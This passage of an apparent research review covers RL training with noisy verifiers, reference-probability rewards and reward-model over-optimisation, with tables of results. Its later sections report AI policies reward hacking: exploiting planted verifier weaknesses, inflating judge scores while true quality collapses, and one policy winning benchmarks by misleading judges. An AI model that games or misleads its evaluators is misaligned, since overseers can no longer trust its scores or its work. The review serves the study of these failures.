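The part of the reward that penalised missing code was never corrupted, so an attempt without a properly marked block of code always scored −0.25. Early in training, many attempts ran out of space before they finished, so some of the improvement may come from learning to finish an answer rather than learning to program. At 40% noise, the share of exercises solved in a single attempt peaked at 75.6%, compared with 81.4% after clean training, but the share solved at least once in sixteen attempts matched the baseline.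 The policy trained with noise could still find the solutions, but less reliably.

Plesner and colleagues also tried multiple-choice, graduate-level science questions. The best scores were 60.0% with clean rewards, 60.4% with 5% noise and 60.3% with 30% noise. This is weaker evidence, because each figure comes from one run and the untrained model already scored 54.0%, so there was only a small gain for noise to reduce.

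Rad and colleagues predicted a threshold where J, the gap between the acceptance rates for good and bad answers, is zero. The threshold also appeared when they trained Qwen2.5 3B for two passes through a set of Python tasks. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, lists some of the scores. With J at 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards. False positives did more damage, as the theory predicts for tasks where correct answers are rare. But the experiment cannot confirm that noise affects only the speed of learning, because two passes may have been too few for the noisy runs to catch up.

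Some models tolerate much less noise than others. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark, close to the 75.9% it reached with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%. J was still 0.4 in that case, so a positive J does not guarantee that a real training run will succeed.

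### Errors that a whole group shares

The results for one prompt can be set out as a grid, with a row for each attempt and a column for each test. Plesner and colleagues corrupted this grid in four ways, each time at a rate of 10%. The table gives the best score that each policy reached on the held-out exercises:

| What the researchers reversed together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean baseline) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
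| The whole grid | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test, for all attempts | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| One attempt, on all tests | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Single results, independently | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors that affected attempts separately lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.6 points, compared with 0.5 to 1.4 points for errors that affected all attempts alike. Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the pattern was the same for both models. This is probably because an error in a single row can lift a bad attempt above a good one in the same group. Reversing the whole grid sometimes inverts the ranking and otherwise leaves it intact.

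The 20% noise that training tolerated was therefore one of the milder kinds of noise. A physician or a model judge who grades attempts one at a time would be more likely to make separate errors, which did more damage at 10% than the milder kind did at 20%.

Even when errors are shared by a whole group, two judges with the same error rate can affect training differently. Suppose each attempt is either right or wrong, and one judge reverses all the verdicts in 20% of groups. For each group, a second judge has a 20% chance of rejecting all the good attempts and an independent 20% chance of accepting all the bad ones. Both judges give the wrong verdict on 20% of attempts. The reversing judge ranks attempts correctly in 80% of groups and backwards in 20%. The second judge ranks them correctly in 64% and backwards in 4%. In the remaining 32%, every attempt gets the same score, so the group gives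 no signal. With either judge, the average push toward good attempts is 60% as strong as it would be without errors, but the reversing judge pushes the policy the wrong way five times as often. For this reason, Plesner and colleagues warn that an overall error rate does not describe the learning signal.

Real verifiers' errors are correlated across attempts at the same question. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) sampled eight answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B for each of 24,998 mathematics questions and scored them with rule-based checkers. The correlation between errors on the same question was 0.53, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that the checker is either right on all eight answers or wrong on all eight. By a standard formula from survey statistics, eight verdicts with this correlation provide about as much information as 8 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.53),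 or about 1.7, independent ones.

The correlation depended on how the answer was written. It was close to zero for answers with units, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. This makes sense if a checker that cannot read one way of writing a root rejects it in every attempt. Differences in difficulty could also explain part of the correlation, because errors would appear to cluster in groups if the checker were wrong more often on hard questions. Xin did not separate the effects of difficulty and answer form.

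Shared errors need not do much harm within one group. If a checker rejects all eight attempts, the group gives no signal, but it does not reward a wrong answer. But a checker's blind spot remains when the same question returns. In the experiments with reversed grids, by contrast, a group misled the policy on one occasion and usually corrected it on the next.

### Correcting for known error rates

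If developers know how often a verifier is wrong, they can try to compensate. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed two ways to do so in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. In one of their tests, the verifier accepted 10% of wrong answers and rejected 20% of right ones, so J was 0.7.

The backward correction repairs the reward itself:

corrected reward = (observed reward − false-positive rate) ÷ J

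An accepted answer now scores (1 − 0.1) ÷ 0.7, or about +1.29, and a rejected one scores (0 − 0.1) ÷ 0.7, or about −0.14. The verifier accepts a right answer 80% of the time, so a right answer's average score is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, or 1. A wrong answer is accepted 10% of the time, so its average is 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14, or 0 apart from rounding. On average, each answer gets the score a perfect verifier would give it. However, dividing by J (here 0.7) magnifies random variation when J is small.

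The forward correction weights each accepted attempt in the update by the false-negative rate, here +0.2, and each rejected attempt by that rate minus 1, here −0.8. The average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for a right answer and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 for a wrong one. On average, right answers therefore contribute nothing to the update, and wrong answers become less likely. This makes right answers more likely, because the probabilities must add up to 100%. The average update has the same direction as in clean training and 70% of its strength. The method needs only the false-negative rate and avoids dividing by J.

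Backward correction would have no effect if the corrected rewards were fed into GRPO as usual. GRPO normalizes the rewards in each group, so +1.29 and −0.14 produce the same advantages as 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected rewards in the update in place of the usual advantages.

With artificial noise, both corrections brought results close to those of training on clean rewards. The researchers then used a real rule-based checker for mathematics, which mainly erred by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format. During training, a small language model re-examined a random sample of the rejected answers to estimate the false-negative rate. Across four models, the forward correction raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the uncorrected checker. The largest model scored 25.2% before training, 41.1% after training without the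 correction, and 43.1% after training with it.

Using the small model's second opinions to overturn individual rejections worked less well, and on three of the four models it gave lower accuracy than the uncorrected checker. This is probably because a mistaken second opinion rewards a particular wrong answer, while a slightly inaccurate estimate of the error rate only shifts the weights a little.

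The corrections may help partly for reasons other than removing noise. If the error rates are constant and J is positive, uncorrected scores already push the policy in the right direction on average. The corrections also change how strongly accepted and rejected attempts affect training, which might help by itself. A harder test by Cai and colleagues gives some reason to suspect this. They rejected right answers 5% of the time in some formats and 45% in others, and accepted 20% of wrong answers. Every right answer was still far more likely to be accepted than any wrong one, so accuracy should have improved according to the analysis based on J. Without a correction, average accuracy instead fell from 20.3% to 17.6%, which the error rates alone do not explain. With the forward correction, it rose from the same starting point to 31.9%.

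Either way, the method needs an error rate that someone can estimate, a second checker that is right where the first is wrong, and errors that depend little on the question. Gupta and Joshi report that Zhu and Kang trained models with answer keys containing the models' own typical mistakes, and that the forward correction then failed even with the true error rates.

### A test suite with real gaps

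Injected noise usually varies when the same answer is scored again, but a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how this affects training and fixed the main criteria before collecting the data. One set of runs used the original MBPP tests as the reward, about three per exercise, and the other used a replacement set with about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise. The runs were otherwise the same. Each trained a programming model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 exercises for 400 steps, and there were five runs for each reward.

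The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but policies trained on them ended only 0.20 points behind the others in held-out performance on the larger test suite, with an upper bound of 0.75. Zhang had set 1.5 points in advance as the largest acceptable loss. However, training added only 1.6 to 2.9 points, depending on the benchmark. A loss of 0.75 points would be between a quarter and a half of that gain, so the experiment does not show that the gaps in the weak tests were harmless.

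False positives were much more common on exercises where the weak tests had gaps that could be detected before training. To find these gaps, Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the larger set. On exercises where this check found a gap, 45.9% of the attempts rewarded during training were false positives, compared with 2.1% elsewhere. Repairing the tests for the 18 worst exercises would remove about half of all the false positives. The larger set also had faults. On inspection, only about 48% of the programs that passed the weak tests but failed the larger set were definitely wrong.

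The policy does not seem to have learned to seek out the gaps. False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded attempts in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no clear trend. The untrained model had already produced most of these wrong outputs. Longer runs of 800 steps on two other small models also showed no growth, although a moderate increase could easily have gone undetected for one of the models.

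The scoring rule helps to explain this. A wrong program that passes the tests gets the same reward as a correct one, so GRPO does not favour it when both appear in a group. In the earlier calculation, answers with an invented medical guideline spread because the judge accepted them more often than good answers. The weak tests could favour wrong programs only in groups with no correct program. In about 12% of the groups with at least one rewarded attempt, every rewarded attempt was a false positive. A more capable policy, or one trained for longer, might still find gaps in the tests that these small models missed.

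### When random rewards raise scores

Rulin Shao and colleagues found in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that random rewards could improve a model's mathematics, even though a reward that ignores the answer has a J of zero and should teach nothing. According to Gupta and Joshi's account of the paper, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 improved little or got worse with random rewards. Even for Qwen, most of the gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent competition.

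One explanation is that training strengthened skills the model already had, because each update was clipped to limit how far it could change a word's probability. With a limit of one fifth in either direction, a word with a probability of 90% cannot fall below 72%, but its upper limit is 108%, which no probability can reach, so the clip never restricts its rise. Random updates therefore make likely words even more likely on average. Qwen2.5-Math already tends to reason by writing code, and reinforcing that habit could improve its answers without any information from the reward.

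Contamination is another possible explanation, because the model may have seen the benchmark before. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Other researchers think the clipping effect is too small to explain the results and point to the strength of the model, since they also found gains outside the Qwen family. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

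Whatever the cause, a rising score on an old benchmark is poor evidence that the policy learned anything from a noisy reward. Gupta and Joshi recommend comparing each reward with a random one, on more than one family of models and on benchmarks newer than those models. Few studies can rule out the problem, since 44 of the 46 in their survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Plesner and colleagues left mathematics out, partly because of these conflicting results. The experiments on reward correction used Qwen models and MATH-500, though the forward correction also helped a Llama model.

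### Errors that a policy can learn to cause

Across the 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi find that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. This explains some results that seem to conflict. Random reversals of up to 20% did little damage in the MBPP experiments, yet Zhu and Kang called noisy data destructive. Zhu and Kang's answer keys contained the model's own mistakes, so the model was rewarded for repeating them. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

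Egashira and colleagues, whose results Gupta and Joshi also report, altered the verifier on arithmetic tasks so that it accepted wrong answers with a particular feature, which a policy could exploit. When the feature was the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with the unaltered verifier. When it was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a feature that got wrong answers accepted only half the time. The damage depended on how much the feature raised the chance of a reward, multiplied by how often the policy used it at the start of training.

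Using a perfect verifier on every tenth training step turned a permanent plateau into a delay, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the policy kept producing the rewarded feature. In medicine, this would require an error-free expert panel to grade half of all training steps.

Most of the other experiments reversed verdicts at random, so a policy could not raise its score by changing its style, length or tone. Their tolerance figures therefore cannot be applied to a judge whose errors depend on such features. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a small model judge, held-out performance peaked early and then declined while the judge's scores kept rising. Planting a known weakness, as Egashira and colleagues did, shows what happens once a policy exploits it, but cannot show which weaknesses a physician, a reward model or a rubric has, or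 how many training steps a policy would need to find them.

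## Experiments that use a reference answer instead of a verifier

Many questions come with an expert's answer but no program that can compare free text with it. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026) gives the example of whether quantum physics is deterministic, where the reference answer is "No". An exact-match rule would reject the equivalent answer "Quantum physics is not deterministic". *AutoVerifier* (2026) points out that exact matching is not enough when reasoning models write longer and more varied answers.

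A model judge can recognise a paraphrase, but it makes other mistakes. *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a judge that gave no credit to an adequate medical answer because the answer left out secondary details. The same judge gave full credit to an answer that matched only one of the four conditions in the reference.

In 2025, several groups tried methods that don't compare the policy's answer with the expert's. These methods keep the policy's reasoning, replace its final answer with the expert's, and measure the probability the policy assigns to that answer given the reasoning. Reasoning that makes the expert's answer more probable gets a higher reward. The measurement takes a single pass through the text and needs no second model, because a language model already assigns a probability to every token.

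### Two reward formulas

Let p₁ to pₙ be the probabilities that the policy gives to the n tokens of the reference answer, each calculated after the question, the reasoning and the earlier tokens of the answer. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, multiply them. Their method is called VeriFree:

VeriFree reward = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, average them instead and subtract a baseline, the average probability of the same tokens when the policy answers without reasoning:

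RLPR reward = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n − baseline, with negative results set to 0

Suppose a patient is pale and tired, and the recorded diagnosis is "iron deficiency anaemia", which we can treat as three tokens. One chain of reasoning notices the low iron stores in the blood test. Another blames a lack of vitamin B12. With invented probabilities, the two rewards work out as follows:

| | "iron" | "deficiency" | "anaemia" | Product (VeriFree) | Average | Average minus baseline (RLPR) |
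|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices low iron | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Blames vitamin B12 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0 |
| No reasoning | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.70 | (baseline) |

Both formulas favour the first chain, though neither involves checking an answer that the policy wrote.

VeriFree's product is the chance that the policy would go on to write exactly the reference answer. After the first chain, a verifier that accepted only those three words would give a reward of 1 about 68% of the time and 0 otherwise. VeriFree gives 0.68 every time, so its average reward is the same but varies less. This equivalence holds only if the reference is the only correct answer and no other wording of it counts as correct.

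VeriFree uses the reward in two ways. It subtracts the average reward of the other attempts and uses the result to reinforce the reasoning. It also uses the reward to set how strongly the policy learns to copy the reference answer after that reasoning. Without this second use, training would push the policy to write the reference answer "6" even after a calculation that ended in 7. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this teaches the policy to give answers that don't match its reasoning.

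### Steadying the signal

The product of the token probabilities is very sensitive to a single improbable token, such as an unusual synonym. In an example from Yu and colleagues, one chain gives the reference tokens probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, and another gives them 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. The second product is five times the first, but the averages are 0.54 and 0.55. Long answers are more likely to contain an improbable token. VeriFree avoids the problem by training only on questions whose reference answers have fewer than seven tokens.

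RLPR subtracts a baseline from each score, which is meant to remove the part that comes from the question and the reference answer rather than the reasoning. The baseline is the same for every attempt at a question, so subtracting it would change nothing under GRPO. Any effect under GRPO must come from setting negative results to zero, which gives the same score to all reasoning that does worse than no reasoning.

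RLPR also drops questions on which the attempts' rewards barely differ, because GRPO could otherwise magnify meaningless differences. It drops a question when the standard deviation of its rewards falls below a threshold, which follows a moving average as training proceeds. Dropping only questions with identical rewards would remove very few, because the rewards are probabilities and are almost never exactly equal.

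Yu and colleagues removed these features one at a time and tested the results on TheoremQA and Minerva, two sets of science and mathematics questions. The full method scored 55.4 on TheoremQA and 56.5 on Minerva. Removing the baseline lowered the scores by 2.7 and 2.4 points, and removing the filter lowered them by 2.9 and 1.4. When they used the likelihood of the whole answer instead of the average, the scores fell to 33.5 and 34.2, below the untrained model's 41.4 and 37.6.

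### A lower bound on the probability of the answer

In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) average the policy's probability of reaching the reference answer over all the reasoning it might write, and aim to maximise the logarithm of that average. Samples of reasoning don't give an unbiased estimate of this objective's gradient, so their method, JEPO, maximises a lower bound on the objective instead. The bound follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of several logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average.

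If the two chains about the pale patient were the only possible ones and equally likely, the average probability of the reference would be 0.385, and the natural logarithm of that average would be −0.96. The average of the two chains' logarithms would be lower, at −1.42. Raising the average of the logarithms tends to raise the logarithm of the average, but the two goals are not identical. JEPO's improved version narrows the gap between the two figures by averaging the probabilities from several attempts, usually four, before taking the logarithm.

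JEPO also trains the policy to copy the reference answer, but doesn't reduce the weight of this copying when a chain of thought is poor. On short mathematical answers, Tang and colleagues found that a small copying term worked best. They suspect that a large one leads the policy to memorise the answer regardless of its reasoning.

### Results on short answers

VeriFree used about 61,000 training questions from WebInstruct, a collection that covers subjects such as physics, finance and biology. RLPR used 77,000 from the same collection, with the mathematics questions removed. The model judge in the table is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that another group had trained to decide whether an answer is equivalent to the reference. MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA are multiple-choice tests across many subjects. RLPR's average covers four general and three mathematical benchmarks.

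| Method, base model and test | Before training | Rule-based verifier | Model judge | Reference probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriFree, Qwen3 8B, MMLU-Pro | 59.8 | – | 65.9 | 67.2 |
| VeriFree, Qwen3 8B, SuperGPQA | 31.0 | – | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| RLPR, Qwen2.5 7B, seven-test average | 40.9 | 52.6 | 52.0 | 53.6 |
| RLPR, Llama 3.1 8B, seven-test average | 35.6 | 38.5 | – | 42.3 |
| RLPR, Gemma 2 2B, seven-test average | 19.9 | 25.3 | – | 26.0 |

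The Qwen models got most of their improvement whichever reward was used, and the choice of reward changed the score by less than two points. RLPR's larger advantage on Llama is more interesting, partly because random rewards have raised scores mainly on Qwen models. Neither group tested a random reward.

VeriFree improved the 8-billion-parameter model's MMLU-Pro score by 10.3 points in mathematics, but less in law (5.9) and health (3.9). In health, the model scored 64.3, slightly below the 64.9 of the model trained with the judge. The questions were multiple choice, so even the law and health scores measure whether the model picks an agreed answer, not whether it gives good advice.

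Yu and colleagues also tested the reward directly. People marked eight responses to each of 100 questions, and the researchers calculated how often each reward ranked a correct response above an incorrect one, counting ties as half. The rule-based verifier scored 0.95 on mathematics but only 0.61 on general questions, mostly because it rejected correct answers. The model judge scored 0.92 and 0.69, and the probability reward did better than both on general questions. For a right-or-wrong verifier, 0.61 corresponds to a J of about 0.22. Training Qwen with such a verifier still added 11.7 points, which is consistent with the theory of random errors, since it predicts a gain when J is positive.

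JEPO's experiments used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. On MATH test questions, JEPO matched training with a rule-based verifier. The larger model scored 70% with JEPO, modestly higher than with the verifier. Tang and colleagues then used about 22,000 questions from the Numina mathematics collection, where the verifier could not handle at least 40% of the answers. When a model judge helped mark the test, JEPO scored slightly higher than training with the verifier, especially on the answers that the verifier could not handle. Training on the verifiable questions alone also improved performance on the others.

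Later comparisons support the general idea but don't rank the methods consistently. When Yu and colleagues ran VeriFree on Qwen2.5 7B, it averaged 49.4, below the rule-based verifier and the model judge. They also found that its results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Xiao and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on 50,000 WebInstruct questions, and their own reward averaged higher than VeriFree, the rule-based verifier or the model judge. Each of these groups found that its own method was the best or close to it.

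*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt et al., 2026) compared the rewards on two models with 3 billion parameters. When the Llama model always chose its most likely next token, its accuracy on MATH was 42.7% after training with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, 44.2% with VeriFree's product, 44.0% with RLPR's average and 43.3% with a logarithmic reward. When the model sampled its answers at random, its accuracy was 34.7% with the logarithmic reward and 41.4% with the right-or-wrong reward.

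### What happens with long answers

The product of the token probabilities is useless as a reward for long texts. Before training, the Llama model in these experiments gave the tokens of reference proofs an average log-probability of −1.29. For a 300-token proof, the product is then about 10⁻¹⁶⁸, so no attempt earns a noticeable reward. The logarithm of the product is about −386, and better reasoning can still raise it noticeably.

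Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested this on proofs and on general instructions with mostly long answers. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns the reference text a higher probability. For Llama on proofs, perplexity stayed at 3.62 with VeriFree's product. It fell to 3.04 with the logarithmic reward and with JEPO, and to 3.05 with RLPR's average without the baseline. But plain imitation learning, with no reasoning, also reached 3.04.

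The successful rewards matched imitation largely by eliminating the reasoning. With the logarithmic reward, the reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to about 9, including formatting. Early in training, the reference answer tended to be less probable after longer reasoning, so training favoured shorter reasoning. On short mathematical answers, the reasoning also shrank at first but then grew back. Penalising short reasoning kept it long on proofs but gave worse results. In this experiment, reinforcement learning on long answers therefore ended up copying them, using more computation than imitation would.

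Tang and colleagues found that JEPO eventually did better than imitation on proofs, with both 8 and 70 billion parameters. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that those runs were about ten times as long as their own and used larger batches, so reasoning may help with enough training. Much of JEPO's gain also depended on the copying term, since JEPO levelled off at a worse score without it. Both studies scored models by the probability they assigned to the reference proof, and nobody marked the proofs that the models wrote.

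Averaging over a long answer creates another difficulty, because most of its tokens depend little on the reasoning. In the anaemia example, only "iron" distinguishes the two diagnoses. Raising its probability from 0.10 to 0.80 raises the three-token average by 0.23, but would raise the average over a 100-token report by only 0.007. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) proposes giving more weight to tokens whose probability varies most between attempts. This would pick out "iron", but could also pick out a phrase that varies only with writing style.

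Other proposals for open-ended tasks change what the reward measures. *OPERA* (2026) rewards a step of self-reflection if it raises the probability of the reference, but ignores the size of the increase so that the policy gains nothing extra from chance fluctuations. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) extracts checkable points of content and style from the reference, which is close to writing a rubric.

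### When the reference is not the only good answer

The reference answer to the question about ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets might advise asking a pharmacist. Reasoning that leads to a sound recommendation of paracetamol could then make that answer less probable and earn a low reward. This error is systematic, so training can amplify it.

In mathematics, training with a single reference answer appears to do little damage. Zhou and colleagues trained one model with one reference per question and another with several equivalent answers, and the extra answers helped only slightly. But these were different ways of writing the same result, such as 8/5 and 1.6. Tang and colleagues note that a complete solution would add up the probabilities of every acceptable answer, which takes a lot of computation even when a program can list them. Nobody could list every acceptable reply to a patient.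 *DARL* (2026) rewards answers that differ somewhat from the reference, to prevent overfitting to it, but still requires a reference accepted as correct.

A reward based on the reference's probability can also give credit to wrong answers that are close to the reference. Xiao and colleagues score the policy's own answer by how probable the reference is after reasoning that tends to produce that answer. On a counting problem whose answer was 14, their reward was 0.752 for "14", 0.313 for "13" and almost zero for "94". Partial credit for 13 may help a model learn to count, but in a prescription, a dose that looks close to the right one could still be dangerous.

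When experts disagree, the choice of reward formula can affect whether the policy learns to give only the majority's answer or both answers. For example, 60% of the reference answers for many similar knee injuries might recommend surgery and 40% physiotherapy, with nothing in the records to explain the difference. If q is the probability that the policy gives to surgery, and each recommendation is a single token, VeriFree's average reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q). This is highest when q is 1, so training pushes the policy towards always recommending surgery. With a logarithmic reward, the average is 0.6 log q + 0.4 log(1 − q), which is highest when q is 0.6. The policy then recommends each treatment as often as the experts did, even if the experts who recommended physiotherapy were right.

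## Experiments with human raters and model judges

When a request has many good answers, such as a request for advice or a short story, a single reference answer is of little use, and a person or a model has to judge the quality of each attempt. Researchers need to compare these judgements with a more trustworthy measure to find out whether training on them improves real quality. Asking people to grade a policy's answers throughout a training run would be very expensive.

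Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of human raters by replacing them with a model. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then trained policies on the small models' scores and scored the policies with the large model to show when the small models' scores had become misleading.

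### The over-optimisation curve

As training went on, the small model's score kept rising. The reference judge's score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that this formula fitted the reference judge's score well:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in true quality over the starting policy, d is the square root of the KL divergence from that policy, and the logarithm is natural. The constant α reflects how much quality improves per unit of d, and β how quickly the proxy's errors eat into the improvement. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.3, the curve looks like this:

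| Distance from the starting policy, d | KL divergence, d² | Gain in true quality, R |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 2.6 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 (peak) |
| 20 | 400 | 2.0 |
| 28 | 786 | 0 |
| 35 | 1,225 | −2.3 |

The curve peaks where its slope, α − β − β log d, equals zero, which gives d = e^(α/β − 1). The gain falls back to zero at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far from the start as the peak. Because α/β is in the exponent, a slightly more robust reward model, with a slightly smaller β, can be much more useful. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.3 to 0.25 would move the peak from 10.3 to 20.1 and raise the best gain from 3.1 to 5.0. In the experiments, larger reward models had a smaller β, while α hardly changed.

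Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. More data helped beyond that point, but Aouad and colleagues later derived a bound under which each further gain requires many times more comparisons. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

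A KL penalty didn't raise peak true quality. At any given KL divergence, true quality was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty only made training stop earlier on the same curve. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

The researchers chose the formula by trying several curves and keeping the one that fitted best. It can't be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement. A related formula, d(α − βd), has better evidence and describes picking the highest-scoring of n answers without training a policy. The researchers chose it using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000.

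### Why quality falls

Random errors in the reward model would not produce this curve. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects for both quality and noise, in proportion to their variances. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of quality, 80% of any rise in the proxy score comes from quality. Quality therefore rises less than the score, but it never falls.

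The decline must therefore have another cause. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute it to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers long after this stops helping. This exploitable error won't show up on the reward model's test set if the test answers are no longer than the training ones.

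One remedy is to collect new comparisons on the policy's latest answers and train a new reward model. If the policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the formula implies an extra gain of βd log k. In the example above, four stages would raise the gain at d = 10.3 from 3.1 to 7.4. Gao and colleagues derived this result but didn't test it. It assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the stages' distances add up to d. The remedy also requires new human work at each stage, whereas an answer key can be reused without any.

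Training can go too far even without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation and similar methods train the policy directly on recorded pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less so. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three such methods on summarising Reddit posts, using GPT-4 to compare the policies' summaries with human ones. Quality again rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Policies that were allowed to move far peaked after only a quarter of the data. Gao's formula fitted these results with half the error of a curve quadratic in the KL divergence, but a curve quadratic in d fitted about as well as Gao's formula. The evidence for a peak is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the curve's exact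 shape.

Gao and colleagues name two dangers that their experiment could not test, and later experiments found evidence of both. The first is that human raters may approve of answers that only look good. The experiment could not show this because a reference judge stood in for the raters. The second is that a policy may actively manipulate its judge, which they thought their own policies were too weak to do.

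### Judges that reason before they score

Model judges have improved a great deal since 2022, especially those that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether these reasoning judges also provide better rewards for training. The reference judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller Qwen3 judges.

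Some of the judges learned to give a score immediately, while the others learned to reason before scoring. The reasoning judges began by copying the reference judge's written reasoning and scores. They then trained by reinforcement learning with an exact reward, since a program can compare a judge's score with the reference judge's. The reward was 1 for a perfect match and fell in proportion to the square of the error, so a judge that was off by three marks received 1 − 9/81, or about 0.89.

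The researchers used each judge as the reward to train three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) for up to 1,200 steps. A reasoning judge had to generate separate reasoning for every attempt, so running it took as many processors as training the policy. The reference judge graded the policies on 1,000 requests held back from training.

Non-reasoning judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters all led to severe reward hacking. Most policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the judge used to train them, while their scores from the reference judge rose and then collapsed. With larger judges, the reference scores peaked higher and collapsed later. KL penalties of four strengths did not prevent the collapse, in line with the earlier finding by Gao and colleagues.

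With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reference judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge also did very well on Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which another model, here GPT-4.1, compares each answer with one from a fixed competitor. In creative writing it won about 90% of comparisons with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. That put it above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3, both far larger and more capable systems.

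Liu and colleagues read the policy's answers and found that it had won by misleading the judges, not by writing well. The judges' instructions already warned about answers designed to obtain a high score, and a more specific warning did not help the reference judge. The two Qwen policies did not reach the same level on Arena-Hard, so the outcome seems to depend partly on the starting model. But the one success shows that a small policy can learn to mislead a much larger judge that was not used in its training.

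In the case that the researchers examined most closely, training with a reasoning judge still led to reward hacking, but of a kind that the reference judge could not detect. The reference judge's scores alone are therefore not enough to show that reasoning judges solve the problem, even though they appear to.

### Why a judge's test results can mislead

Developers usually choose a judge by measuring how well it agrees with trusted verdicts on a fixed set of answers. Liu and colleagues did this too, using a measure on which 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The results did not predict what happened in training:

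| Judge used as the reward | Agreement with the reference judge | How the reference judge rated the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Scores collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, given written criteria | 89.7 | Scores collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 89.3 | High |
| 8B, reasoning learned without copying | 86.0 | Scores collapsed |
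| 8B, copied reasoning, but much shorter | 79.9 | Scores collapsed on the whole |

The 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with the reference judge more often than the 4-billion-parameter judge did, but only training with the smaller judge produced policies that the reference judge rated highly. The judge with the highest agreement had a list of criteria for each request, but training with it did not produce such policies either. Neither did training with an 8-billion-parameter judge that had learned to reason on its own, although it agreed with the reference judge as often as the 4-billion-parameter judge did.

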